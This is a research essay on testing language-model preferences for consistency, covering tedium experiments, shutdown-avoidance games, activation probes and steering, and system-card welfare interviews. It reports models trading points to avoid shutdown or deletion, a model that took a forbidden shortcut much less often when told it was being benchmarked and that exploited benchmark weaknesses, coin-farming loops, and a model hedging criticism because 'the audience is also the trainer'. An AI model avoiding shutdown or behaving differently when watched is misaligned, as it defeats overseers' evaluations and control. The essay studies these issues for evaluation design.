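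The models could do better work, since a plea for effort improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to some outcomes, since texts written for a sponsor with a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no sponsor. A conscientious translator might work equally hard whichever charity benefited, so the result does not prove that the models were indifferent. But a tester cannot assume that promising a model something it ranks highly will motivate it. Wang and colleagues' design requires only that the model care which task it does, not that such promises motivate it.

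### Short lists of dull work

The three tedious tasks in Wang and colleagues' study were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, writing one-sentence metaphors and inventing humorous meanings for acronyms. Each trial offered two lists of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. The pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, except for metaphors, which ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model made 900 choices, with the order of the two lists randomised.

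Eighty crossword clues take more text than 80 temperatures, so comparing lists with the same number of items would mix up tedium and length. Wang and colleagues therefore compared tasks at the same output length. For each model and task they fitted the curve

P(chooses shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₂ T)))

where T is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter list, including any written reasoning, and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. They then averaged the curves over a common range of lengths and took the difference:

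tedium gap = average P for tedious tasks − average P for creative tasks

If a model chooses the shorter list 75% of the time when the tasks are tedious and 45% of the time when they are creative, the gap is 30 percentage points.

The models usually chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The gap's correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could be chance (*p* = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models were more likely to choose both short tedious lists and long creative ones. Among the models that never reason first, the gap grew mainly because the more capable ones chose short tedious lists more often.

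### One aversion or a conditional desire?

This is the closest published case to the invented model that wants brevity only in code reviews, although these models chose how much work to take on rather than how much to write about a fixed piece of work. They tend to choose less work when the task is tedious. They do so less often when it is creative, and some choose more.

A single, constant aversion to tedium could produce the same choices. Suppose every item is worth −1 to a model if it is tedious and +1 if it is creative. The model would rather sort 10 words than 20, because −10 is better than −20, and would rather write 20 metaphors than 10. It always cares about the same thing, just as Dietrich and List's Pauline always cares about politeness.

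The two accounts predict different choices between kinds of task. A model with the constant aversion should prefer writing 10 metaphors to sorting 10 words, and prefer doing nothing to sorting. A model that only desires brevity when given a tedious task need not have either preference. The experiment cannot distinguish the accounts because both lists in each trial contained the same kind of task, but a tester could do so by offering a choice between a tedious list and a creative one.

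Tedium may not be the cause. Only the tedious tasks have correct answers, so a tendency to avoid mistakes could lead a model to sort 80 words instead of 160 without leading it to write fewer metaphors. Matching the tasks by output length also gives the tedious lists more items, because a converted temperature usually takes fewer tokens than a metaphor. A model that avoids large numbers of items would then appear to dislike tedium. Copying long sentences would be a useful extra task, because it is dull, hard to get wrong and closer to the creative tasks in length per item.

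Under all of these explanations, the variation is systematic. The six tasks used the same prompt template, so its phrasing is unlikely to explain the difference between them, though a different template might change the size of that difference.

### Cycles and position bias

In two further experiments, Wang and colleagues had models choose between questions, mostly from Quora, and between work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. These options differ in kind, so a model's choices can form a cycle, in which it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. More capable models produced fewer cycles among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67.

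Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, which position bias affects. They argue that the source of a cycle should not matter, because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent either way. It does matter to someone who wants to know what the model prefers. Three pairwise choices can turn out in eight ways, two of them circular. A model that always takes the first option will therefore produce a cycle in 25% of triples when the order is random, and so will a model that answers at random. Even a model with a firm ranking that gives the wrong answer one time in ten will produce cycles in

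0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

of triples. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation with capability weakened to −0.60 for questions. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which is well within the range of chance for 13 models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* similarly reports few cycles in economic choices and attributes the main failures of consistency to features of the test that should be irrelevant.

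Some of the position biases were very large. Between two work tasks that it valued equally, Llama 3.3 70B would favour the one listed first by odds of 257 to 1. When two options were equally attractive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the one listed second about 84% of the time if they were questions, but the one listed first about 76% of the time if they were work tasks. Claude's bias depends on the kind of task and is easy to predict, but it is not plausibly a desire for whichever question comes second or whichever work task comes first.

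Wang and colleagues removed position bias from their rankings of questions and work tasks, but the curves in the tedium experiment have no term for it. Suppose a model without position bias would choose the shorter list in 80% of tedious trials and 40% of creative ones. If it instead took the first option in 60% of all trials regardless of content, its observed rates would be 62% and 46%, and the gap would shrink from 40 points to 16. If weaker models have more position bias, the gap could appear to grow with capability even if the aversion did not. Calculating the correlation separately for reasoning and non-reasoning models reduces this problem, because the non-reasoning models had much stronger biases on average. Some of the problem remains because the biases also vary within each group.

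### Four rooms of letters

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, nearly every model most preferred questions designed to elicit what models write when they can write about anything. Tagliabue and Dung, who also ran the well-being questionnaire, tested a similar preference by making models give something up to act on it. They first asked three Claude models open questions such as what they would most like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 most often chose consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 often chose AI and creativity.

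Each model then explored a text-based environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters from users. One room had letters on the model's preferred topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour with a preview of every letter, the model could enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait. It had to reply to each letter it read. Tagliabue and Dung ran ten sessions per model under each of three conditions:

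- **Free choice:** the model could enter any room at no cost.
- **Entry costs:** after four letters, the model received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the preferred room, 2 for the criticism room and 10 for either of the others.
- **Rewards:** after four letters, entering the preferred room earned 2 coins, the criticism room 20 and the others 10.

The table shows the average share of letters that came from the preferred room. A model that read equally from every room would score 25%.

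| Model | Free choice | Entry costs | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

### When a fall under cost is orderly

A model that gives up a preferred option when its price rises is not showing an unstable preference, because the price is a relevant difference. Suppose a letter on a preferred topic is worth 30 coins to a model and a critical letter is worth 5. If they cost 20 coins and 2 coins, as the rooms did in the experiment, the preferred letter leaves a surplus of 10 coins and the critical one a surplus of 3, so the model chooses the preferred letter. If the price of the preferred letter rises above 27 coins and the other price stays the same, the model switches, and the same values explain both choices. To test for such a trade-off, a tester would raise the price in steps and check that the model chooses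 the preferred letter less often, then lower the price and check that the rate recovers.

Tagliabue and Dung used only one set of prices, and it is hard to tell whether Opus 4 responded to them. Its share of preferred letters fell by 5.6 points under costs and 9.3 under rewards, but variation between sessions gives standard errors of about 4.3 and 6.6 points, so chance could explain either fall. Opus 4 also read more preferred letters per session when they cost money, 6.0 compared with 4.6. Their share fell only because its reading of letters from the other rooms increased even more. Sonnet 4's share fell by 27 points under costs, with a standard error of 5.7, which is too large a fall to be chance.

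That still does not show that Sonnet 4's fall was an orderly trade-off. One payment let a model enter a room and read as many letters as it liked, but Sonnet 4 did not understand this and sometimes paid to enter the preferred room repeatedly without reading anything. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. A model that misunderstands the price may change its choices even if it values the letters as much as before.

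Tagliabue and Dung argue that even the reduced shares suggest a strong preference, because the preferred room cost ten times as much as the criticism room, and demand for most goods falls roughly in proportion to the rise in price. This comparison assumes that coins are worth saving, but the models, unlike people with money, had nothing else to spend them on and usually finished with most of the 200 unspent. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend coins.

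The reward condition has a more serious problem. Models received coins for entering a room, so a model could collect them by walking in and out of the criticism room without reading a letter. The share of letters it read that were on its preferred topics therefore doesn't measure how it weighs letters against coins. In one session, Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins, which takes at least 59 entries, but read only 11 letters. Three of those (27%) were on its preferred topics, which is close to its average for the condition, so the share doesn't show that it was repeatedly entering the room for coins. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 1,150 coins in sessions of only ten minutes.

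Opus 4 fell into a different kind of loop in two reward sessions. In one, it stopped in the hallway after writing that it should resist accumulating coins, and in the other it became fixated on collecting them. Without these two sessions, its share under rewards would be 36% instead of 33%. Tagliabue and Dung point out that the models would all have behaved alike if they had only been maximising coins. The differences between models suggest that the letters still had some influence, but do not show how many coins a preferred letter was worth. Charging or paying for each letter would make that easier to measure.

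A model's choices may respond sensibly to cost without reflecting its own preference. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen, for example, 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. Such choices show only that people took the larger amount, but the models wrongly attributed to them a preference for the chosen currency. The models then copied that preference, favouring the currency less as it became more costly.

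### Giving up points to avoid shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, did vary the intensity of the consequences in steps. They gave eight models a game similar to Hung's numbered ramp. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points and has the stated goal of maximising them. Picking 3 also brings one of five outcomes a model might dislike, at an intensity from 0 to 10: shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, loss of capabilities or reduced computing power. A sixth version offered free time to a model that picked 2. Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 answers at each intensity and classified the 48 combinations of model and outcome.

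| How often the model takes three points | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes smoothly with intensity | 1 | 2.1% |
| Changes steadily or switches sharply, with a moderate or large effect | 4 | 8.3% |
| Changes significantly, but weakly or irregularly | 17 | 35.4% |
| Shows no trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the first two rows, 10.4% of the combinations, as coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the three points until the chance of deletion reached 50% and then stopped. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

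The classification probably makes the models look less orderly than they were. A model counts as coherent only if its rate of taking three points never moves in the wrong direction from one intensity to the next. If a model's true rate fell evenly from 100% at intensity 0 to 0% at intensity 10, chance would still produce at least one rise about 60% of the time with 50 answers per level, and the model would land in the third row. Some of the combinations in that row changed a great deal. In the deletion game, GPT-4o went from always taking the three points to never taking them.

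The last row is also ambiguous, because an obedient model might keep taking the points regardless of its preferences, as on Hung's ramps. The Claude models were especially reluctant to give up the three points, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that safety training may outweigh competing interests.

Only the intensity of the outcome varied in the main game, so the game could have detected a conditional preference only if it depended on that intensity. Suppose a model prefers to avoid shutdown only while it is helping someone. Nobody in the game needs help, so the model would take three points at every intensity, and the classification would record no trade-off. The game also could not distinguish a model that prefers to avoid shutdown only during games from one that always does. The 54.2% figure therefore cannot show how many models lack preferences about these outcomes in other circumstances.

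Mikaelson and colleagues changed the circumstances once, by telling the models that this was the final round. A model that avoids losing capabilities only to protect its future points should then stop avoiding the loss. GPT-5's aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they interpret as partial support for the idea that it was protecting future points. But they collected only 10 answers per level this time, a fifth as many as before. The slope of GPT-5's fitted curve changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and with so few answers even an unchanged slope would probably have fallen just short of significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's curves barely changed.

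Some apparent trade-offs may also be reactions to a word in the prompt. The prompt defines intensity 0 as no shutdown at all, yet the curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers puts its chance of taking the three points at that level at only about 10%. GPT-4o seems to have given up points to avoid a shutdown that was not going to happen. No shutdown happened at the other intensities either, because Mikaelson and colleagues had no means of shutting down or deleting the models. Wang and colleagues classify the game as a test of stated preferences.

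A tester could still use the same game to help find conditional preferences by running it in two situations, for instance with a user waiting for an answer and with no work under way. If a model gave up the points at a lower intensity while a user was waiting, and the result held across several wordings, its aversion to shutdown would depend on having someone to help. The tester would also have to run the intensity-0 version in both situations, to check that the model was responding to the shutdown and not to the mention of one.

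## Preference signals inside the network

Suppose the model that writes short code reviews and long tutorials passes every test described so far. Its behaviour still doesn't show whether the change of task alters how it evaluates a short reply or just triggers a habit of stopping early. If the developer has published the model's weights, researchers can also examine the calculations behind a choice. The shift is less likely to be an accident if one internal signal favours short replies in reviews and long ones in tutorials, and changing that signal changes the length.

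### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called an *activation*. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each activation contains 5,376 numbers.

A *linear probe* predicts something from an activation **x** by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights **w** and a constant *b* that work best on known examples, then test the probe on new ones. *Steering* changes the activation while the model is running, often by adding a multiple *c* of the probe's own weights:

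score = **w** · **x** + b

steered activation = **x** + c**w**

If an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the probe has weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of zero, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Steering with *c* = 0.5 changes the activation to (3.3, 1.4) and raises the score to 3.1. If the model's choice also changes, its later calculations respond to the direction of the probe's weights. A probe alone cannot show this, because a network can hold information that doesn't affect its choices.

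### A probe trained on choices between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the task preferences of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model from Alibaba. They offered each model two tasks at a time and asked it to choose and complete one. From these choices they fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The probes predicted a task's utility from an activation recorded when the prompt contained only that task. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and fitted utilities.

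| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| New tasks on a topic left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A probe could score well by recognising the kind of task, since Gemma usually prefers maths problems to harmful requests. Leaving a whole topic out of the training data makes this harder. As a second control, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately. The size of the encoder matters, though. In an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a small encoder reached only 0.35 on new topics. A reader objected that this baseline was too weak, and a larger encoder then did much better.

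### When the prompt changes the preference

A probe that only recognises topics should give a task the same score whatever the model currently prefers. Gilg and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the named subject, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task.

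The researchers also set two preferences against each other, for example by giving a maths problem about cheese to a model whose prompt said that it loved cheese and found maths tedious. The correlation was still 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. Of the 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest change in score between the two versions in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so a mention alone cannot explain the difference.

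These results make it unlikely that the probe detects only a fixed description of the task. But the prompts specified what the models should like, whereas a model with a context-conditional desire for brevity would prefer brevity in a code review without being told to. A closer test would use settings like Trhlik and colleagues' vlog and school essay, which change the task without stating a preference.

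### Personas with opposed preferences

Gilg and colleagues next gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They call Gemma without a persona the Assistant. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so if a probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had a correlation close to −0.15 with the sadist's utilities. The correlation for the probe trained on the Assistant was +0.24.

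A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6% of the variance, so its sign is more interesting than its size. But the sign may depend on the method. The earlier report gave −0.16 for a character with the same name and description, using a probe from a neighbouring layer and a different token.

A probe trained on any one of the seven characters predicted the preferences of each of the others better than the similarity between their utilities would suggest. But its predictions correlated more with the preferences of the character it was trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the character it was meant to predict (0.43). The characters therefore share only part of the signal, and the rest is specific to each character.

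Gilg and colleagues ran a more direct test with 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They placed a reply fulfilling each request in Gemma's turn and recorded the scores there. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

| | Assistant | Sadist |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

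The probe on Gemma reversed its ranking and the one on the encoder did not, so the reversal probably reflects more than the content of the conversation. However, the reversal appeared in only one of the four combinations of model and position that Gilg and colleagues tried. The gap narrowed without changing sign for Gemma at the end of the user's message and for Qwen in both positions. A persona called Aura, which believes it has experiences, did not reverse the ranking, so adding a persona is not enough by itself.

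The signal transferred much less well when training, rather than a prompt, had changed the preferences. Gilg and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to be a sadist. The original model's probe predictions correlated at −0.10 with the copy's preferences, and the copy's probe predictions correlated at +0.05 with the original's, even though each probe worked well on its own model. Results were better in a smaller Llama model. Its probe beat the comparison based on similarity for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into it, but Gilg and colleagues picked the best layer for each character.

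### Changing the signal

To test whether Gemma uses the signal, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. They used 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. When they subtracted the direction from the first task and added it to the second, each time at 6% of an activation's typical size, Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time. When they reversed the signs, that rose to about 99%. Using a random direction instead had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after seeing these results, so the exact range needs confirmation on new pairs.

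The same direction also worked under all six personas, moving the average choice rate from about 5% to 95%. It could make the sadist persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so it does not simply make Gemma obey its persona prompt.

The probe predicted preferences better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering with it moved Qwen's choice rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, in a small trial with ten pairs. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design may be responsible, since it sends each token through only some parts of the network. The probe's direction may also be the wrong one for changing choices. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in three models the best directions for predicting a property were not the best ones for changing behaviour.

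Gemma can also choose without this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every activation at a given layer, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. So although the direction is an effective place to intervene, other parts of the activation must carry enough information for Gemma to make nearly all the same choices.

### What a shared signal registers

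The signal may be broader than a preference between tasks, perhaps something like general approval. Gilg and colleagues' probe also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) likewise report that models make many kinds of evaluative judgement along one dominant dimension.

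A reader of the earlier report suggested that the probe might detect which text is likely to appear in the answer. The reply was that the probe reads one task at a time, with no alternative in the prompt. That rules out a signal that only compares two options. But each prompt asks the model to do the task, so the score could partly reflect how ready the model is to comply.

Even a signal that registers exactly what a model favours would not show why. In the "choose" and "pick" model, a probe might score short replies high after "choose" and low after "pick", and steering might lengthen or shorten the replies. This model would then pass the same kinds of test as Gemma, so the tester would still need the marks of a relevant difference to distinguish its wording effect from a conditional desire.

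### The missing control

A better experiment would compare how the signal responds to relevant changes of circumstances and to rewordings that keep the meaning. Some of the rewordings have to alter the model's choices, because if every choice stays the same, we would expect a steady signal whichever account is correct.

| Signal when a relevant change alters the choice | Signal when a rewording alters the choice | Likely explanation |
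|---|---|---|
| Changes with the choice | Stays the same | The rewording affects a later step or bypasses the signal |
| Changes with the choice | Changes with the choice | The signal registers what is favoured, whatever the cause |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The signal describes the task, or the choice depends on something else |
| Stays the same | Changes with the choice | The signal depends on surface features of the text |

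The first result would be the most useful because the signal could then help separate conditional desires from wording effects. Gilg and colleagues did not make this comparison. Trhlik and colleagues compared changes of setting with changes of wording, but they measured only choices. Their comparison used Llama-3.3-70B, which is open, so other researchers could train a probe on it and reuse the prompts.

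The closest evidence in Gilg and colleagues' paper comes from copying activations between prompts. They took the activation at the end of the user's message from a prompt with two tasks and inserted it into a prompt with the tasks in the opposite order. In follow-up tests, this reversed Gemma's choice 84% of the time. The rate was still 75% when the second prompt called the tasks 1 and 2 instead of A and B, but it fell to 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The activation therefore partly encodes which position to pick. These tests copied the whole activation, so they do not show how the probe's score responds to rewording.

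Research on factual statements suggests that preference probes may become less reliable when questions are reworded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typing errors, unusual word order and translation. The less a statement resembled ordinary text, the harder it was to tell from the activations whether it was true. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline was not just due to using old probes on unfamiliar text. A tester who rewords preference questions should check that a probe can still predict choices within each wording, because a changed score might otherwise mean only that the probe has stopped working.

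### Is the preference there before the choice?

Gilg and colleagues apply their probe to a task before the model has to choose, which suggests that some evaluation happens before the choice. Chetvergov and colleagues looked for this in the models they had asked for ratings, choices and free answers. They trained probes on activations from the last token of the prompt and on the average activation during the answer. The table gives median results for models trained to follow instructions.

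| What the probe predicts | End of prompt | During the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one response (correlation) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Choice between two prepared responses (accuracy) | 73% | 77% |
| Values expressed in a free answer (correlation) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Choice between its own answer and a prepared one (accuracy) | 50% | 64% |

The accuracy figures give each outcome equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the activations encode a completed decision more clearly than the prompt alone does. They expected this, because activations during the answer contain the answer. Only the first column could reveal a preference that precedes the choice. For ratings and ordinary choices, its figures are not far below those in the second, so the results are compatible with such a preference.

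Low figures in the first column are weak evidence that no preference was there, because the probes identified only 77% of ordinary choices even while the model was writing them down. They may have missed the rest partly because Chetvergov and colleagues compressed each activation to 256 numbers. The 50% in the last row may have arisen because these models usually chose their own answer, and a probe that always predicted this would score exactly 50%.

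Probes for ratings also worked on other collections of situations, while probes for choices did worse there than a baseline with shuffled labels. This fits reasonably well with the results of Gilg and colleagues, whose probe also evaluates one option at a time and worked on new topics. A model may evaluate single options similarly across situations without having an equally general signal for which of two options it will choose.

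A successful probe at the end of a prompt can also mislead, because the activations may only reflect the model's next words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles that a model eventually solved, recording its activations just before it named a wrong candidate. Their probes identified the candidate it was about to name 97% of the time, but its final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate.

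The timing of a decision also varies between models that reason before answering. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a signal inside two such models to predict whether they would call an external tool. The prediction was usually right even before the models had written any reasoning. Steering along that early signal reversed up to 79% of decisions in one condition, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. But *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model deciding whether to intervene, and its decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the decision was readable at the prompt. A tester who runs the rewording control on a reasoning model should therefore record the signal before the reasoning starts and after it ends.

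## How to read and design a consistency test

Gilg and colleagues could look for a preference inside Gemma because Google had published its weights. When a developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders depend on tests of what the model says and does. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed tests in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, has a long section on the model's welfare, much of which concerns whether the model gives the same answers regardless of who asks and how they ask.

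### What Anthropic's interviews measure

Anthropic wrote 41 opening questions about Mythos 5.1's situation, on topics such as consciousness, autonomy and model retirement. Claude Opus 4.7 conducted about 25 interviews on each question, varying its style, persona and follow-up questions. When a question concerned something potentially negative, Mythos 5.1 also rated its own sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). Its average rating was 4.41, slightly above neutral.

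A language model then judged how well the positions in different interviews agreed. In further interviews, Anthropic told the interviewer to lead Mythos 5.1 towards either positive or negative answers, and compared the average ratings. The table shows what these and other measures capture.

| What Anthropic varied | Result for Mythos 5.1 | What the measure captures |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewer's style, persona and follow-up questions | Agreement of 7.53 out of 10, where 8 is "essentially the same position" | A mixture of random variation, wording effects and who is asking |
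| The direction in which the interviewer leads | A shift of 0.69 points in self-rated sentiment | Sensitivity to pressure |
| The stage of training | No view moved steadily in one direction | Change in the model itself |
| One property of a task, such as its difficulty | A preference for inventive and high-stakes tasks | What the model values in a task |
| What the model gives up for a change in its own treatment | Chose the change in 25% of trades against helpfulness | Sensitivity to cost |

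Because the interviewer varied several things at once, we can't tell from the 7.53 how much of the remaining disagreement comes from phrasing and how much from chance. Anthropic could separate the two by running some interviews several times from a fixed script.

Hedging may also raise the consistency score. In 93.9% of responses, Mythos 5.1 warned that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic notes that the model tends to list considerations instead of taking a stance, and the answers in 25 interviews can be very similar even if none reaches a conclusion.

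The model's shift of 0.69 is between those of Claude Opus 5 (0.58) and Claude Mythos 5 (0.85), and Anthropic describes the model as robust to leading questions. But the shift is larger than the differences between the models' average ratings, which range from 4.38 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 4.66 for Opus 5, so a comparison of two models needs to use the same interviewers for both.

Using a different version of the interview may matter as much. *Section 5*, an online summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes that model's self-rated sentiment as mildly negative. In the September card, the same model averages 4.43, on the positive side of neutral. The model's weights did not change, so the difference could come from the questions, the interviewer or the scoring. Hung similarly found that results depended on how the questions were asked.

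For the task preferences, Anthropic generated families of tasks that differ in one property, such as difficulty or stakes, and recorded how often the model chose each task over a fixed set of alternatives. This design separates the effect of difficulty from the effects of other properties that usually accompany it. But it doesn't vary the situation in which the model chooses, so a model that likes hard problems only when nobody is in a hurry would appear to like them in general.

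A change in a model's answers is not inconsistency if it reflects new information. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41%, but at 15% to 35% after reading internal documents about itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model's self-rated sentiment as among the most consistent of any model so far, based on interviews that did not supply those documents.

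The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

### What a single score gets wrong

A pooled score can make a rule look like instability, as in the three-model calculation. Anthropic's trades are a real example. Mythos 5.1 sometimes chose better treatment for itself over being more helpful, but almost never when that choice would cause someone more than trivial harm. Averaging those choices would make its interest in its own treatment look weak and erratic, while the separate results suggest an interest that gives way when someone would get hurt.

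A model can also score as stable because every question came from one setting. In all of Anthropic's automated interviews, an AI interviewer asks a Claude model about its own circumstances. Anthropic also interviewed Mythos 5.1 during its training, and in one of those conversations the model said it would hedge criticism of Anthropic more because "the audience is also the trainer". If that is accurate, the model's answers could agree perfectly across a thousand interviews of this kind without showing what it would tell someone else.

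A tester should call a preference "context-dependent" only if they can name the condition and predict where the next reversal will occur. Otherwise, knowing about these errors can lead them to apply the label to every inconsistency. Suppose a model reverses its usual choice in 6 of 20 contexts. The tester should rerun the same 20 contexts before looking for a reason. If each reversal is random with a probability of 30%, about two of the original six will reverse again, and the chance that at least five do is about 1%. If the same six reverse again, something about those contexts probably matters, though it may only be their phrasing. If they do not, there is no pattern for context to explain.

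### Conditions that never arise in the test

The most serious failure of a consistency test cannot be detected from the score. If a model's preference changes only under a condition the test omits, its answers will be consistent and the tester will have no reason to look further.

Larger samples help only if the condition can occur in them. If the condition is that nobody is testing the model, openly testing it a million times will not help. A sample can also miss a condition that is rare. Suppose the condition occurs in one of every 10,000 real conversations and the tester samples 4,000 of them. The chance that none contains it is 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%. If the model has ten million daily conversations, the condition will arise about a thousand times a day.

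Anthropic also tested whether a model could avoid detection by misbehaving rarely and at random, by asking models to take a particular action 1% of the time. Mythos 5.1 never took it in 4,000 attempts unless the prompt supplied a random number or a method for producing one. That is mildly reassuring, but a model with a conditional preference only has to recognise the condition, which doesn't require randomising. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

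They were larger in a small experiment in November. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice gave models a programming task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. (Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models with the same number share their weights but have different safeguards.) peralice began some prompts with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

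| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took the shortcut with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A tester who always included the sentence would conclude that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheats. Fable 5.2 also took few shortcuts across most of peralice's other tempting tasks, yet it exploited weaknesses in a programming benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison in the table uses only one sentence in one environment. The sentence might work as a reminder to behave well rather than as information about being watched. A tester could check this by adding a control sentence about good behaviour that doesn't mention measurement.

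Either way, the difference matters for safety. Being measured doesn't make a shortcut any better for the user, but it might change how much a model that wants a good score values the shortcut. The model would then have a context-conditional desire to take shortcuts when nobody is checking, which would be more worrying than random cheating at the same average rate.

In its constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how far the newest card checks this. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema finds little or no information on whether that awareness made the choices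 better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the other results for it.

Misalignment means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately from misalignment that appears everywhere. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It makes a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment, that the expected harm is low, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

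### When training supplies the answers

If training has taught a model what to say about its own welfare, the model will give every interviewer the same answers, even under leading questions, whether or not it has the preferences it describes. A high consistency score is therefore weak evidence that the preferences are real. Suppose a settled preference would produce such a score 90% of the time and a trained script 95% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should lower the probability of a settled preference only from 50% to 49%.

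This objection is at the centre of a dispute about Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic asked the model about its circumstances in both neutral and flattering terms, and the model's internal emotion-related activity barely changed. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad sign because the flattering versions were so manipulative that an honest respondent would have been angry. He argues that a model that reacts to both versions in the same way has probably recognised both as tests. He also points to answers that echo Anthropic's phrases and to different answers outside evaluations, and concludes that Opus 4.7 has learned to give approved answers.

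The argument from framing is the weakest part of this case. If the model had reacted strongly to the flattering words, critics could have called it unstable, so it is hard to see which result would have counted in its favour. The model's different answers elsewhere are better evidence. When Mowshowitz asked Opus 4.7 the question in a friendlier conversation, it largely agreed with the criticism. But Mowshowitz accepts that this is another self-report, and that the model may again have told its questioner what he wanted to hear.

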